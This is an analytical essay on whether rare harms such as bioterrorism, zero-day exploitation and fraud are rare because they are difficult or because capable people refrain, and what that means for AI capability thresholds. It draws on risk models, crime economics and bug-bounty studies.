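# Are rare harms rare because they are hard, or because few people try? Evidence for AI capability thresholds

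## Two explanations for a rare harm

Biological attacks are very rare, although many people have studied the relevant sciences. Universities in the United States awarded 9,797 research doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2024, including 1,092 in microbiology and immunology, according to *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients* from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science and engineering. A slightly narrower NCSES series, *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*, totals about 97,500 doctorates in these sciences between 2014 and 2024.

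There have been fewer than ten attacks over a much longer period. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and no bioweapon has killed more people in the country's modern history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The other incidents on Olvera's list, including a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election and two attempted attacks with ricin letters, killed nobody.

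One explanation is difficulty, meaning the skill, materials and hours of work needed to cause a harm. On this account, some people want to carry out biological attacks but fail or never start. Blum and Neumann (2020), in *Corona and Bioterrorism*, describe terrorists' long fascination with biological weapons as a history of failure.

The other explanation is restraint, meaning whatever keeps able people from acting. Law and conscience can do this, but so can a poor reward or a better option. David Manheim, who founded a research organization concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to do it and are busy. Restraint can also be a practical calculation. Olvera points out that nobody can time or aim a virus, and that an attacker who vaccinates his own side first gives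 the plan away. Someone set on violence will usually do better with a bomb or a gun. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that many armed groups also depend on local people for recruits and money, and that indiscriminate killing would turn those people against them.

Both explanations can be true at once, but how much each contributes matters for judging an AI system that makes a rare skill common. If attacks are rare mainly because they are difficult, some people already want to cause mass harm and lack only the ability, which the system would give them. If attacks are rare mainly because people are unwilling to commit them, many people already have the skill and don't use it. Giving the skill to more people should then add few attacks, provided they are about as unwilling as those who already had it.

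Much of the disagreement is about that proviso. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, and rarely wants to kill strangers. Amodei worries that AI would give the biologist's ability to people who lack the biologist's temperament. *Going Viral*, a study of bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, also cautions that motivation and capability are not independent in practice. If they aren't, the good behavior of today's biologists is an uncertain guide to what other people would do with the same skill.

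### People who could and people who would

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, per year or per person. One fatal bioterrorist attack in roughly forty years is a base rate of about one in forty per year. Latent supply is the people who could cause a harm now, or with modest effort, but do not. Willingness is the share of able people who attempt the harm in a given year. The base rate depends on latent supply, willingness and the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a low base rate could mean that very few people are able to cause the harm, or that many are able but do not want to.

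Latent supply is hard to count even where the government keeps good records of people's degrees. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans are able to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND started with about 100,000 faculty members and doctoral students in the life sciences. He excluded those without the right techniques or equipment, then those who would not work out the method on their own from published protocols. That left between 6,000 and 10,000 people, not counting the private sector.

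Michael Montague started from a wider group of 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists. He assumed that one in ten had a crucial piece of practical knowledge, that one laboratory in ten had suitable equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for the hundreds of days required. Together, those assumptions leave one person in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people in the country.

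The two specialists' estimates for the same country differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the lab at night. A closely supervised scientist may know everything necessary and still hold back because colleagues would see, which is a matter of restraint at least as much as difficulty. The two explanations therefore overlap a little, and a count of "capable people" can already reflect some restraint.

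### Skill barriers and effort costs

A task can be hard in two ways. It can have a skill barrier, which is difficulty that comes from needing knowledge or ability few people have, or an effort cost, which is the hours and money an able person must spend. If a task depends on mathematics that perhaps ten people in the world understand, nobody else could finish it, whatever the pay, so it has a skill barrier. A task that takes 500 hours of dull work has a high effort cost, even though any competent person could do it.

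Computer security has many examples of both. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it in much the same way. An exploit is the working code or method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Someone who finds a vulnerability may still have a lot of work to do before they have an exploit.

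Thomas Ptacek, who did vulnerability research for a living for 15 years, estimates in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that only about a fifth of a researcher's working hours has gone into real computer science. The rest has gone into slow, painstaking work that he likens to enormous jigsaw puzzles, though outsiders tend to think the job is a matter of rare brilliance. For example, exploit developers studied how the libraries that draw fonts arrange data in memory, down to the settings programmers had used to build them. They learned this only because it helped them break into web browsers, which were valuable targets.

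Effort deters people only when the reward is too small to justify it. Ptacek argues that experts neglected routers, printers and much of the other equipment in regional banks and hospital chains because, although a criminal could make money by attacking them, a reliable attack on the Chrome browser was worth far more. Both difficulty and restraint affect this decision, since the hours of work are a difficulty and the better-paid alternative is a form of restraint. If a machine does the work, a person with the same skills and scruples may find the attack worth making.

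Both explanations apply to biology as well. Transformer gives the example of moving exactly 50 microliters of liquid without contaminating it, a laboratory skill that a theater major can't learn just by reading. As for effort, Amodei takes seriously the idea that a process lasting months would demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI system explaining each step. But he thinks this is flimsy protection because ideological terrorists often do put in the time, and he cites the September 11 hijackers as an example.

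People can also overcome skill barriers if they have enough time. The doctorate holders in the NCSES table for 2024 took a median of 6.3 years from starting graduate school to earning the degree. For someone prepared to spend those years, a skill barrier becomes a very large effort barrier. Whether a harm is out of someone's reach therefore depends partly on whether they have a month or a decade.

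### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with the tools that person already had. The comparison matters, because a chatbot that recites a textbook to someone who owns the textbook provides very little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person without AI

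A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that the person does five times as well. Skill barriers and effort barriers produce very different ratios. If an expert who was already part of the latent supply needs 500 hours for a task alone and 50 with AI help, U is 10, measured in tasks per hour. If a novice could never have finished the task alone and joins the latent supply only with AI help, the denominator is zero and U goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has turned a harmless person into a possible threat.

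Many definitions of uplift cover both cases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines uplift as doing complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, refers to help that reduces "expertise, resources, or time". These definitions are sensible for testing a model, but they group a scientist who saves a few weeks with an amateur who could not have started otherwise. None of the definitions, including the ratio, is meant to show how many people would use the new ability to do harm.

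Developers use evidence about uplift to decide when a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter limits on who may use the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set numerical limits on how likely or severe a harm may be. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but capability thresholds are easier to measure and have become the usual choice in biology.

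Estimating risk from capability requires further assumptions. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Tests of a model bear most directly on the chance of success. The number of attempts depends on willingness as well as capability, so a threshold based only on capability rests on an assumption about willingness, even if no one has written it down.

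### Software flaws, fraud and biological attacks

Biological attacks alone are unlikely to show how much of their rarity is due to difficulty and how much to restraint. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. Software attacks and fraud provide many more cases, but they differ from biological attacks in how profitable they are and how much skill they take.

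Fraud is a common harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. These figures include other internet crimes, and Anterola and colleagues, who cite them, treat the total losses as a lower bound. For cybercrime worldwide, they use an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The simplest frauds need a telephone and a believable story. Nearly any adult could attempt one, so lack of skill can't be the main reason that most adults don't.

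Attacks through unknown software flaws are much rarer and require far more expertise. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day. A fix is usually available by then, but attackers can still exploit the flaw against the many users who have not installed it. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They included a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was public, which is narrower than the usual definition. The total therefore measures detected use, not how many such flaws exist or how many people could have found one.

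People make money from software flaws in several ways. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups, and linked nine to criminals seeking profit. People can also earn money lawfully through bug bounties, which software makers pay to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, runs a platform on which federal agencies can set and fund their own bounties. Earning a bounty requires much the same skill as an attack, but the legal danger and most of the moral objection are gone. Bounties therefore let researchers observe how skilled people respond to a reward, and nothing quite like them exists for biological weapons.

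In 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

Biological attacks are the rarest of the three, bring little or no money, and require physical materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. Failure can also be more dangerous than in computer crime. A fraudster whose first hundred messages go unanswered can send another hundred the same afternoon, while a person who mishandles a pathogen may catch the disease. Lessons from software and fraud may therefore apply only partly to biology, and most safely where they concern how people respond to rewards and effort in general.

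## Why counting events cannot separate difficulty from restraint

The expected number of attacks in a year is the product of three quantities:

events per year = able people × willingness × chance of success

Able people include both the latent supply, who could act but don't, and the few who do act. The chance of success is the share of attempts that work. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from lone attackers by the same kind of multiplication, with a few more factors.

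Attack counts can measure only the product of the number of people able to attack and their willingness to try. Suppose a country sees one attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and every attempt succeeds. The number of able people times their willingness must then be 0.1, but countless pairs of numbers multiply to 0.1. A longer record would estimate the product more precisely, but it wouldn't help identify the right pair.

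### Two worlds with the same record

In World A, 1,000 people can carry out the attack, and 1 in 10,000 of them tries each year. In World B, a million people can, and 1 in 10 million tries. Both worlds average 0.1 attacks a year, so a historian with perfect records of the attacks could not tell them apart.

Suppose someone releases a tool that makes another million people able to attack, and they are as willing as those who were already able. Attacks rise from one a decade to about two a week in World A, but only to one every five years in World B. Suppose instead that there is no tool, but a new ideology or a large reward makes 1% of able people willing. World B then has far more attacks than World A.

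| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Attacks a year at present | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacks a year after a tool makes another million people able | about 100 | 0.2 |
| Attacks a year if 1% of able people become willing | 10 | 10,000 |

World A is more vulnerable to new tools and World B to new motives, because the two worlds start with different levels of ability and willingness. Doubling the number of able people doubles the attacks in either world, but adding a million able people multiplies World A's able population by 1,001 and only doubles World B's. Similarly, raising willingness to 1% is a hundredfold increase in World A and a 100,000-fold increase in World B.

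World A is a rather extreme picture of biological attacks. Righetti notes that Americans commit between five and eight homicides a year per 100,000 people, while World A's experts would attempt catastrophes at a rate of ten per 100,000. Righetti's central estimate is much nearer to World B: in a given year, about 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack. But that figure rests heavily on judgment, and the number of able people is no easier to estimate. Of the two specialists who estimated how many Americans could misuse a viral genome, one arrived at 40 to 70 and the other at 6,000 to 10,000. If there had been one attempt in forty years, a pool of 50 people would imply that 1 in 2,000 tries each year, while a pool of 8,000 would imply 1 in 320,000.

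### What willingness depends on

The formula makes willingness look like a fixed trait. Economists usually treat it as the result of a choice. The standard model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person commits an offense if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected value of the offense as

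EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gains, counting satisfaction as well as money, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment, expressed in money. The function U converts an amount into how much it matters to the person. A higher p or f makes the offense less attractive, so fewer people commit it. A catch-all term covers everything else that affects the decision: pay from lawful work, pay from other crimes, and the person's willingness to break the law. On this account, criminals can have the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

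Suppose a fraud would bring in $10,000 and take 100 hours of work, with a 20% chance of conviction and a punishment as bad as losing $30,000. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the risk of punishment is equivalent to losing $6,000, so the fraud is worth $4,000. Such a person stays honest if they can earn $50 an hour lawfully, which would bring in $5,000 in the same time, but commits the fraud if they can earn only $30 an hour, or $3,000.

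If a tool cuts the work to 50 hours, the first person could earn only $2,500 lawfully in that time, so the fraud becomes the better option. That person was already able to commit the fraud, and their conscience and fear of prison haven't changed. Only the hours required have changed, but in the formula willingness rises and the number of able people stays the same.

Becker cites two studies of seven felonies in American states, which found fewer offenses where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier. The chance of conviction usually mattered more. States differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive, but they fit a common view among judges that certainty deters better than severity. A tool that helped offenders avoid detection could therefore increase attempts without teaching anyone how to commit the crime.

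The model works best for crimes committed for money. It can cover a massacre if we treat the killer's satisfaction as part of Y, but we can measure that satisfaction only by observing that the killer went ahead. Punishment also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, though the lawful alternatives and the hours of work probably still affect the decision.

### Weaknesses that nobody attacks

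If willingness depends on costs and benefits, able people should leave many easy opportunities alone, and they do. Florêncio and Herley (2013) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most of the roughly two billion people then online ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% used the same password for several accounts. Yet estimates of the share of users who lost control of an account in a given year were below 5%. If attackers took every opening, that share should have been far higher.

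Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, answer that a criminal working at internet scale does not study one victim and look for the weakest point. He tries one method on a huge number of people, and the method has to pay on average, including all the people on whom it fails. In slightly simplified notation, his expected profit is

profit = (1 − b) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

where p₁ is the chance that the method works on the first user and G₁ is the gain if it does, and so on through all n users. The chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud is b, and C is the cost of attacking everyone.

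Their best example is an attack on someone who protects a bank account containing $100 with the name of a dog. The attack would earn almost nothing. Suppose that 1% of users choose such a password, and that a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one person in a million. Because it is so simple, perhaps 100 criminals try it, and they all get into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds. The expected gain per person attacked falls from $100 to a ten-thousandth of a cent. A criminal who attacked a million people could expect to make a dollar, minus the cost of finding the dogs' names.

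People are also protected from an attack when criminals have a better alternative. Researchers had found an elegant way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN protection.

Even a rich and careless person is safe if criminals can't identify them. Herley works out how hard that can be in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades and millions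 of cases to learn from.

The fact that nobody exploits an open weakness is poor evidence that doing so takes rare skill. Nearly anyone can guess a dog's name, but the cost of guessing a million names to earn a dollar holds criminals back. A tool that made the search almost free would remove that restraint while leaving the number of skilled people about the same.

Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out attackers who want revenge or fame, and those who have picked one particular victim, so their argument applies more directly to fraud than to terrorism. A terrorist doesn't need to profit across a million attempts, but he may still compare a virus with a bomb and choose whichever is easier.

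### When one factor moves another

In the two-worlds example, a tool increases the number of able people but leaves willingness unchanged. In practice, people are more likely to try something if they expect it to work. Suppose the same $10,000 fraud succeeds only half the time, and a failed attempt is as likely as a successful one to end in conviction. The expected gain is now $5,000 and the expected punishment is still $6,000, so nobody who weighs the two would try it, whatever their wage. If a tool then doubles the chance of success, making it certain, the fraud is worth $4,000 again and some people will commit it.

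Righetti makes the same point about biological weapons. A person who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success will probably not try it, but might if it would take three months and have a 20% chance. Using several kinds of evidence, Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who would work for one month, about 32% would continue for three months and about 8% for a year. Cutting the work from twelve months to three would therefore roughly quadruple the number who persist to the end. These estimates are loose, and the range for a full year is 2% to 30%.

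The product is the same whether we count the people who quit as unwilling or as unsuccessful. But the example shows that a tool can change all three factors at once, so World B is less safe from new tools than the table suggests. If the tool that adds a million able people also makes everyone ten times as willing, because the work is faster and more reliable, World B has two attacks a year instead of 0.2.

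The newcomers may also be more willing than the experts. Amodei thinks that most skilled people have too much to lose, and predicts that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive" by making people with less to lose just as able. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

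This effect could be enormous, and nobody could predict it from the record of past attacks. Suppose that World B's million experts try at a rate of 1 in 10 million, as before, but that people without the skill would try at a rate of 1 in 100,000 if they could. Nobody has observed the second rate, because those people never got far enough to be counted. A tool that gave a million of them the skill would add ten attacks a year. The table's method would predict only 0.1 more, because it assumes that newcomers are as willing to attack as the experts.

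The error can go the other way. If the million newcomers in World A were a thousand times less willing to attack than its thousand experts, the tool would add 0.1 attacks a year instead of 100.

There are reasons to expect experts to be the more willing group. A trained biologist knows that such an attack is possible, has access to a laboratory and has a better chance of success. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. Amodei names him along with the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas. Amodei considers such people rare exceptions, but if there are few experts, a few exceptions may amount to a high rate among them.

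Righetti accepts enough of this to reverse the correlation. Righetti estimates that, per million people in each group, 0.3 biologists with doctorates and laboratory training are willing to try each year, compared with 0.03 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.01 of everyone else. This makes the biologists thirty times as likely to try as the general public. Each estimate is very uncertain, and the range for biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million.

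Amodei and Righetti may not disagree, since they are partly describing different things. Amodei's argument is about who would want to kill a great many people. Righetti estimates who would spend at least a month trying to do it with a virus, which depends on who expects to succeed. Amateurs could be more likely than biologists to want this and still make fewer attempts, because they know they would fail. In that case, AI would make them more willing to try as well as more able to succeed. Righetti allows for a little of this by doubling the rate for the two less-trained groups in a scenario where AI can coach people through the work, but both remain far below the biologists. If Amodei is right about what amateurs want, doubling is too small an increase.

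### How little an empty record rules out

The examples so far have taken the event rate as known, but for rare harms even the rate is uncertain. Medical researchers face this problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n observations, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

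The rule estimates how common an event could be and still have a 5% chance of never appearing. If the event has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. After forty years with no attack, for instance, the true rate could be as high as 3/40 a year, or about one attack every 13 years.

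The same arithmetic applies to willingness. Suppose researchers watched 100,000 able people for ten years and saw no attempts. That is a million person-years, so the group's willingness could be anything up to about 3 in a million per year. If a new tool made ten million more people able, and they were equally willing, there could be as many as 30 attempts a year. If the true figure were a hundredth of the upper limit, there would be one attempt about every three years, and the record of no attempts is consistent with both. To show that willingness was no higher than World B's 1 in 10 million, the researchers would have to watch those 100,000 people for 300 years without seeing an attempt.

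Observing one event still leaves the true rate very uncertain. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, a single attack in forty years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from once in about 1,600 years to once in about seven, a 220-fold range.

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of treatments, tells reviewers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients the trial included and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary in a city. If 99% of residents report no burglary, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% of residents respond, the same answer is much weaker evidence.

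For terrorism, it is hard to know which of these situations applies. Plots that police stop early or plotters abandon may never enter a public database. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti they strongly believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over thirty times the public figure. They may have private information or they may be wrong, and outsiders have no good way to check.

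It is also doubtful that the rate is steady. According to figures that Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. Motives can rise and fall with world events, so a decade with few attacks can be a poor guide to the next.

### Moving one factor at a time

Better records would narrow the range of possible event rates, but we still could not tell World A from World B. To do that, we need cases where one factor changed while the others stayed nearly fixed. Economists call such a case a natural experiment if an outside event caused the change and no researcher arranged it.

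Suppose the reward for a skilled act suddenly triples while the skill it requires stays the same. If many more people do it within weeks, they must already have had the skill, or nearly had it, because a few weeks is too little time to learn it from scratch. A slow rise over several years would be harder to interpret, since people could have trained in that time. If the number doesn't rise, either hardly anyone has the skill or the reward is still too small.

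In the opposite case, a new tool suddenly makes the task much easier while rewards, laws and punishments stay the same. If attempts then jump, difficulty had been holding them down. The new attackers would include people who had lacked the skill and people who had it but found the work too long, so it helps to know who they are. If attempts barely change, restraint was probably the main reason they were rare, at least among the people the tool reached.

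## What bug bounties and exploit prices show about unused skill

Bug bounties can provide a natural experiment because a software company can raise the reward overnight without changing the skill required. A quick rise in serious reports would suggest that people with the skill had been using it elsewhere, or not at all. If the number of serious reports barely changes, skill may be scarce, the reward may still be too low, or there may be few serious flaws left to find.

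Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in the reward. If a company doubles its bounties and receives 20% more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means reports rose by a larger percentage than pay did.

### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. The program's rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using internal records from Google, where they worked.

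The paper uses an event study, which compares what happened before and after an event with a known date. It counts 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 outside researchers reported and Google confirmed from January 2023 to December 2024, excluding any from special grants or live events. For comparison, it uses two other Google programs, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open source software, which had kept similar rewards since 2022. Those two programs received reports of 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers.

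The timing was fortunate because few people were yet using AI to find flaws, and Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward changes at competing companies during the period. Both conditions changed in 2025, when reviewers also received a large number of worthless AI-written reports.

After the increase, the average payment rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, and outsiders found 37% more flaws a month, an elasticity of about 0.2. In the comparison programs, the monthly count rose 11%.

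The response was much stronger for some valuable flaws. Google's reviewers sort flaws into tiers by how sensitive the target is. Tier 0 covers targets where a flaw could have global impact. The reviewers rate severity separately, by how damaging the attack is, and give a high-merit label to reports of exceptional quality.

| Type of flaw | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
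|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The large Tier 0 increase rests on very few reports. Researchers had been finding about one such flaw every three months, then found about twenty in six months. That is very unlikely to be chance, and nothing similar happened in the comparison programs. But the interval is wide because a few more reports in the earlier period would have cut the percentage increase sharply. Google also regrouped the targets in its published reward table when it raised the rewards, so a change in labeling could account for some of the increase.

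The severity result fits less well with a large reserve of unused skill. Average pay for severe flaws more than tripled, but researchers found only 55% more of them. High-merit reports tripled after a smaller raise, but a researcher can sometimes earn that label by spending another week on the report. Higher pay seems to have led researchers to put in more effort and choose better targets. There is less evidence that it greatly increased the number of severe flaws they could find.

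An expert who compares hourly returns would respond this way. Suppose 100 hours of searching gives an expert a one in five chance of finding a flaw that earns the top reward. The expected pay was about $63 an hour at the old reward and is about $202 at the new one. An expert who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere will now search for flaws, without having learned anything new.

At the old reward, a tool that cut the search from 100 hours to 31 would have increased the hourly return as much as the raise did. Evidence about the effect of pay is therefore indirect evidence about the effect of required effort. The tool would probably matter more than the raise, since the expert could also finish three searches in the time one used to take.

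### Who found the additional flaws

The number of newcomers to the program stayed about the same each month, but a few were unusually productive in their first six months, and none of those few had come from another Google program. Existing participants also found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more high-merit reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the professionals among them may have "always had the capacity to find such bugs" and that looking for them now paid well enough.

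They distinguish these professionals from incidental researchers, who might notice a flaw while using a Google product for something else. Incidental researchers, who make up most of the participants, need a reward large enough to make writing the report worthwhile, but raising it further has little effect on them. If the distinction is right, the elasticity for all flaws mostly describes incidental researchers, while the larger elasticities describe a few professionals.

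The experts diverted some of their extra effort from other work in the same program. The share of flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by about half, implying a drop from about ten a month to about seven. Some of the productive newcomers may also have come from other companies' programs, which Wang and colleagues could not observe.

Suppose only 100 people in the world can find flaws of this quality, and all of them already do so full time. A company that triples its rewards might attract 20 of them instead of 5. It would measure a high elasticity, even though the number of experts would be the same and other companies would receive fewer reports. The 15 who moved already had the skill, so they had not been kept from reporting flaws to this company by a lack of it. But the company could not conclude that many more people have the same skill.

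It is also uncertain whether the raise caused the increase in the total number of flaws. If it had an immediate effect, the monthly count should break from its earlier trend in July 2024. Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of about 10 flaws a month, but the 95% interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. Using the same test, they found a clearer jump of 2.3 a month in Tier 0 flaws. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the reports, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. Google had launched a separate cloud program in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted some of the extra reports. The higher rewards may also have had a delayed effect, because a serious flaw can take months to find.

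High-value finds tapered off in late 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones in late 2024. A program can run short of findable flaws while it still has plenty of skilled researchers.

### Earlier estimates of the response to pay

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) provided the main estimate before the Google study. It used records of more than 50,000 valid reports made between 2014 and 2020 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for other organizations. The elasticity for a typical program was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% increase in bounties brought 1% to 2% more valid reports. That elasticity is close to Google's figure for all flaws.

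Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the response to larger bounties, because they could not adjust for how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn larger bounties but are harder to find, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports because its flaws were hard to find. They also had no sudden raise like Google's to study. Their statistical corrections accounted for how quickly companies fixed flaws and how many new programs had opened, but not for why companies changed their bounties.

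HackerOne's program managers said that beginners care least about pay and that the best hackers, who have other opportunities, care more. Google's results fit that description. In both cases, an average over all participants hides the people who matter most for difficult attacks.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since a program began. At that rate, researchers find about a quarter as many flaws in week 32 as in week 1. Later flaws earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them, so researchers switched to newer programs.

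The evidence is less clear on how much new programs take away from old ones. Sridhar and Ng's published article, *Hacking for Good*, found no statistically significant effect of new programs on the number of reports to existing ones, but an earlier Stanford thesis with nearly the same title reported a reduction. A new program must draw effort away from the others if hunters are fully occupied, but not necessarily if they have spare time.

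Some people find security flaws but don't report them. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers in which nearly 25% had withheld a flaw because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared legal trouble. These researchers had the skill to find the flaw, but the law deterred them from doing something helpful with it, so counting reports would miss what they could do.

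### Reputation as part of the reward

People who respond weakly to cash may have other motives. A well-known discovery can lead to a job or consulting work, and some researchers want to help. On Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main competitor, researchers earn points that make invitations to private programs more likely, and some programs offer only points.

Reputation can make skill look scarcer than it is. Suppose a discovery brings a $5,000 bounty and a reputation worth $20,000 in future earnings. Doubling the bounty raises the total reward from $25,000 to $30,000, or 20%. If researchers respond in proportion to the total, they will find 20% more flaws. A company that counts only the cash will calculate an elasticity of 0.2 and might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone else has the skill.

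*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a race between ethical and malicious hackers, in which ethical hackers compete for reputation as well as a bounty. In the model, a higher bounty makes them work harder and raises their chance of finding a severe flaw first. The best bounty size depends partly on how much reputation they gain and how much money an attacker could make from the flaw.

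Sridhar and Ng used Twitter followers to measure the prominence of companies on HackerOne, and found that a company at the 75th percentile received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. This counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which fame is the main attraction, because well-known companies should then receive many more reports. Hackers may care more about their standing among peers than about the name of the company, or reputation may matter less to them than they say.

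We cannot use bounty data to estimate how many people would attack someone, because bounty hunters respond to different rewards than people who sell vulnerabilities to criminals. A bounty hunter, for example, can put a discovery on a résumé instead of having to hide it.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, doubts that all bounty hunters can resist temptation, and suggests that hackers report flaws where the bounty is better than the criminal alternative. Sridhar and Ng found that financial and retail companies, whose flaws are easier to turn into money, received fewer reports than others. This fits Stamos's suggestion, but the estimates were imprecise, and banks may just have better security.

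### When other work disappeared

During the pandemic, many security researchers lost their jobs or went on leave, so an hour of bug hunting cost them less in lost earnings. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared activity on Bugcrowd in March to May 2020 with the same months in other years.

The number of active researchers rose 72% from 2019 to 2020, and valid reports rose 172%, from 9,525 to 25,864. People who joined during the three months measured in 2020 submitted 10,737 of that year's reports. They are unlikely to have learned the skill from scratch in that time, so many people must already have been able to find ordinary software flaws but had preferred to spend their time on other things.

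But most of them found the same flaws. Bugcrowd's programs normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and the share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36% to 16%. This implies that paid reports rose by only a fifth, from about 3,400 to 4,100. Doubling the number of able people who try can therefore produce much less than double the discoveries if they all search the same places.

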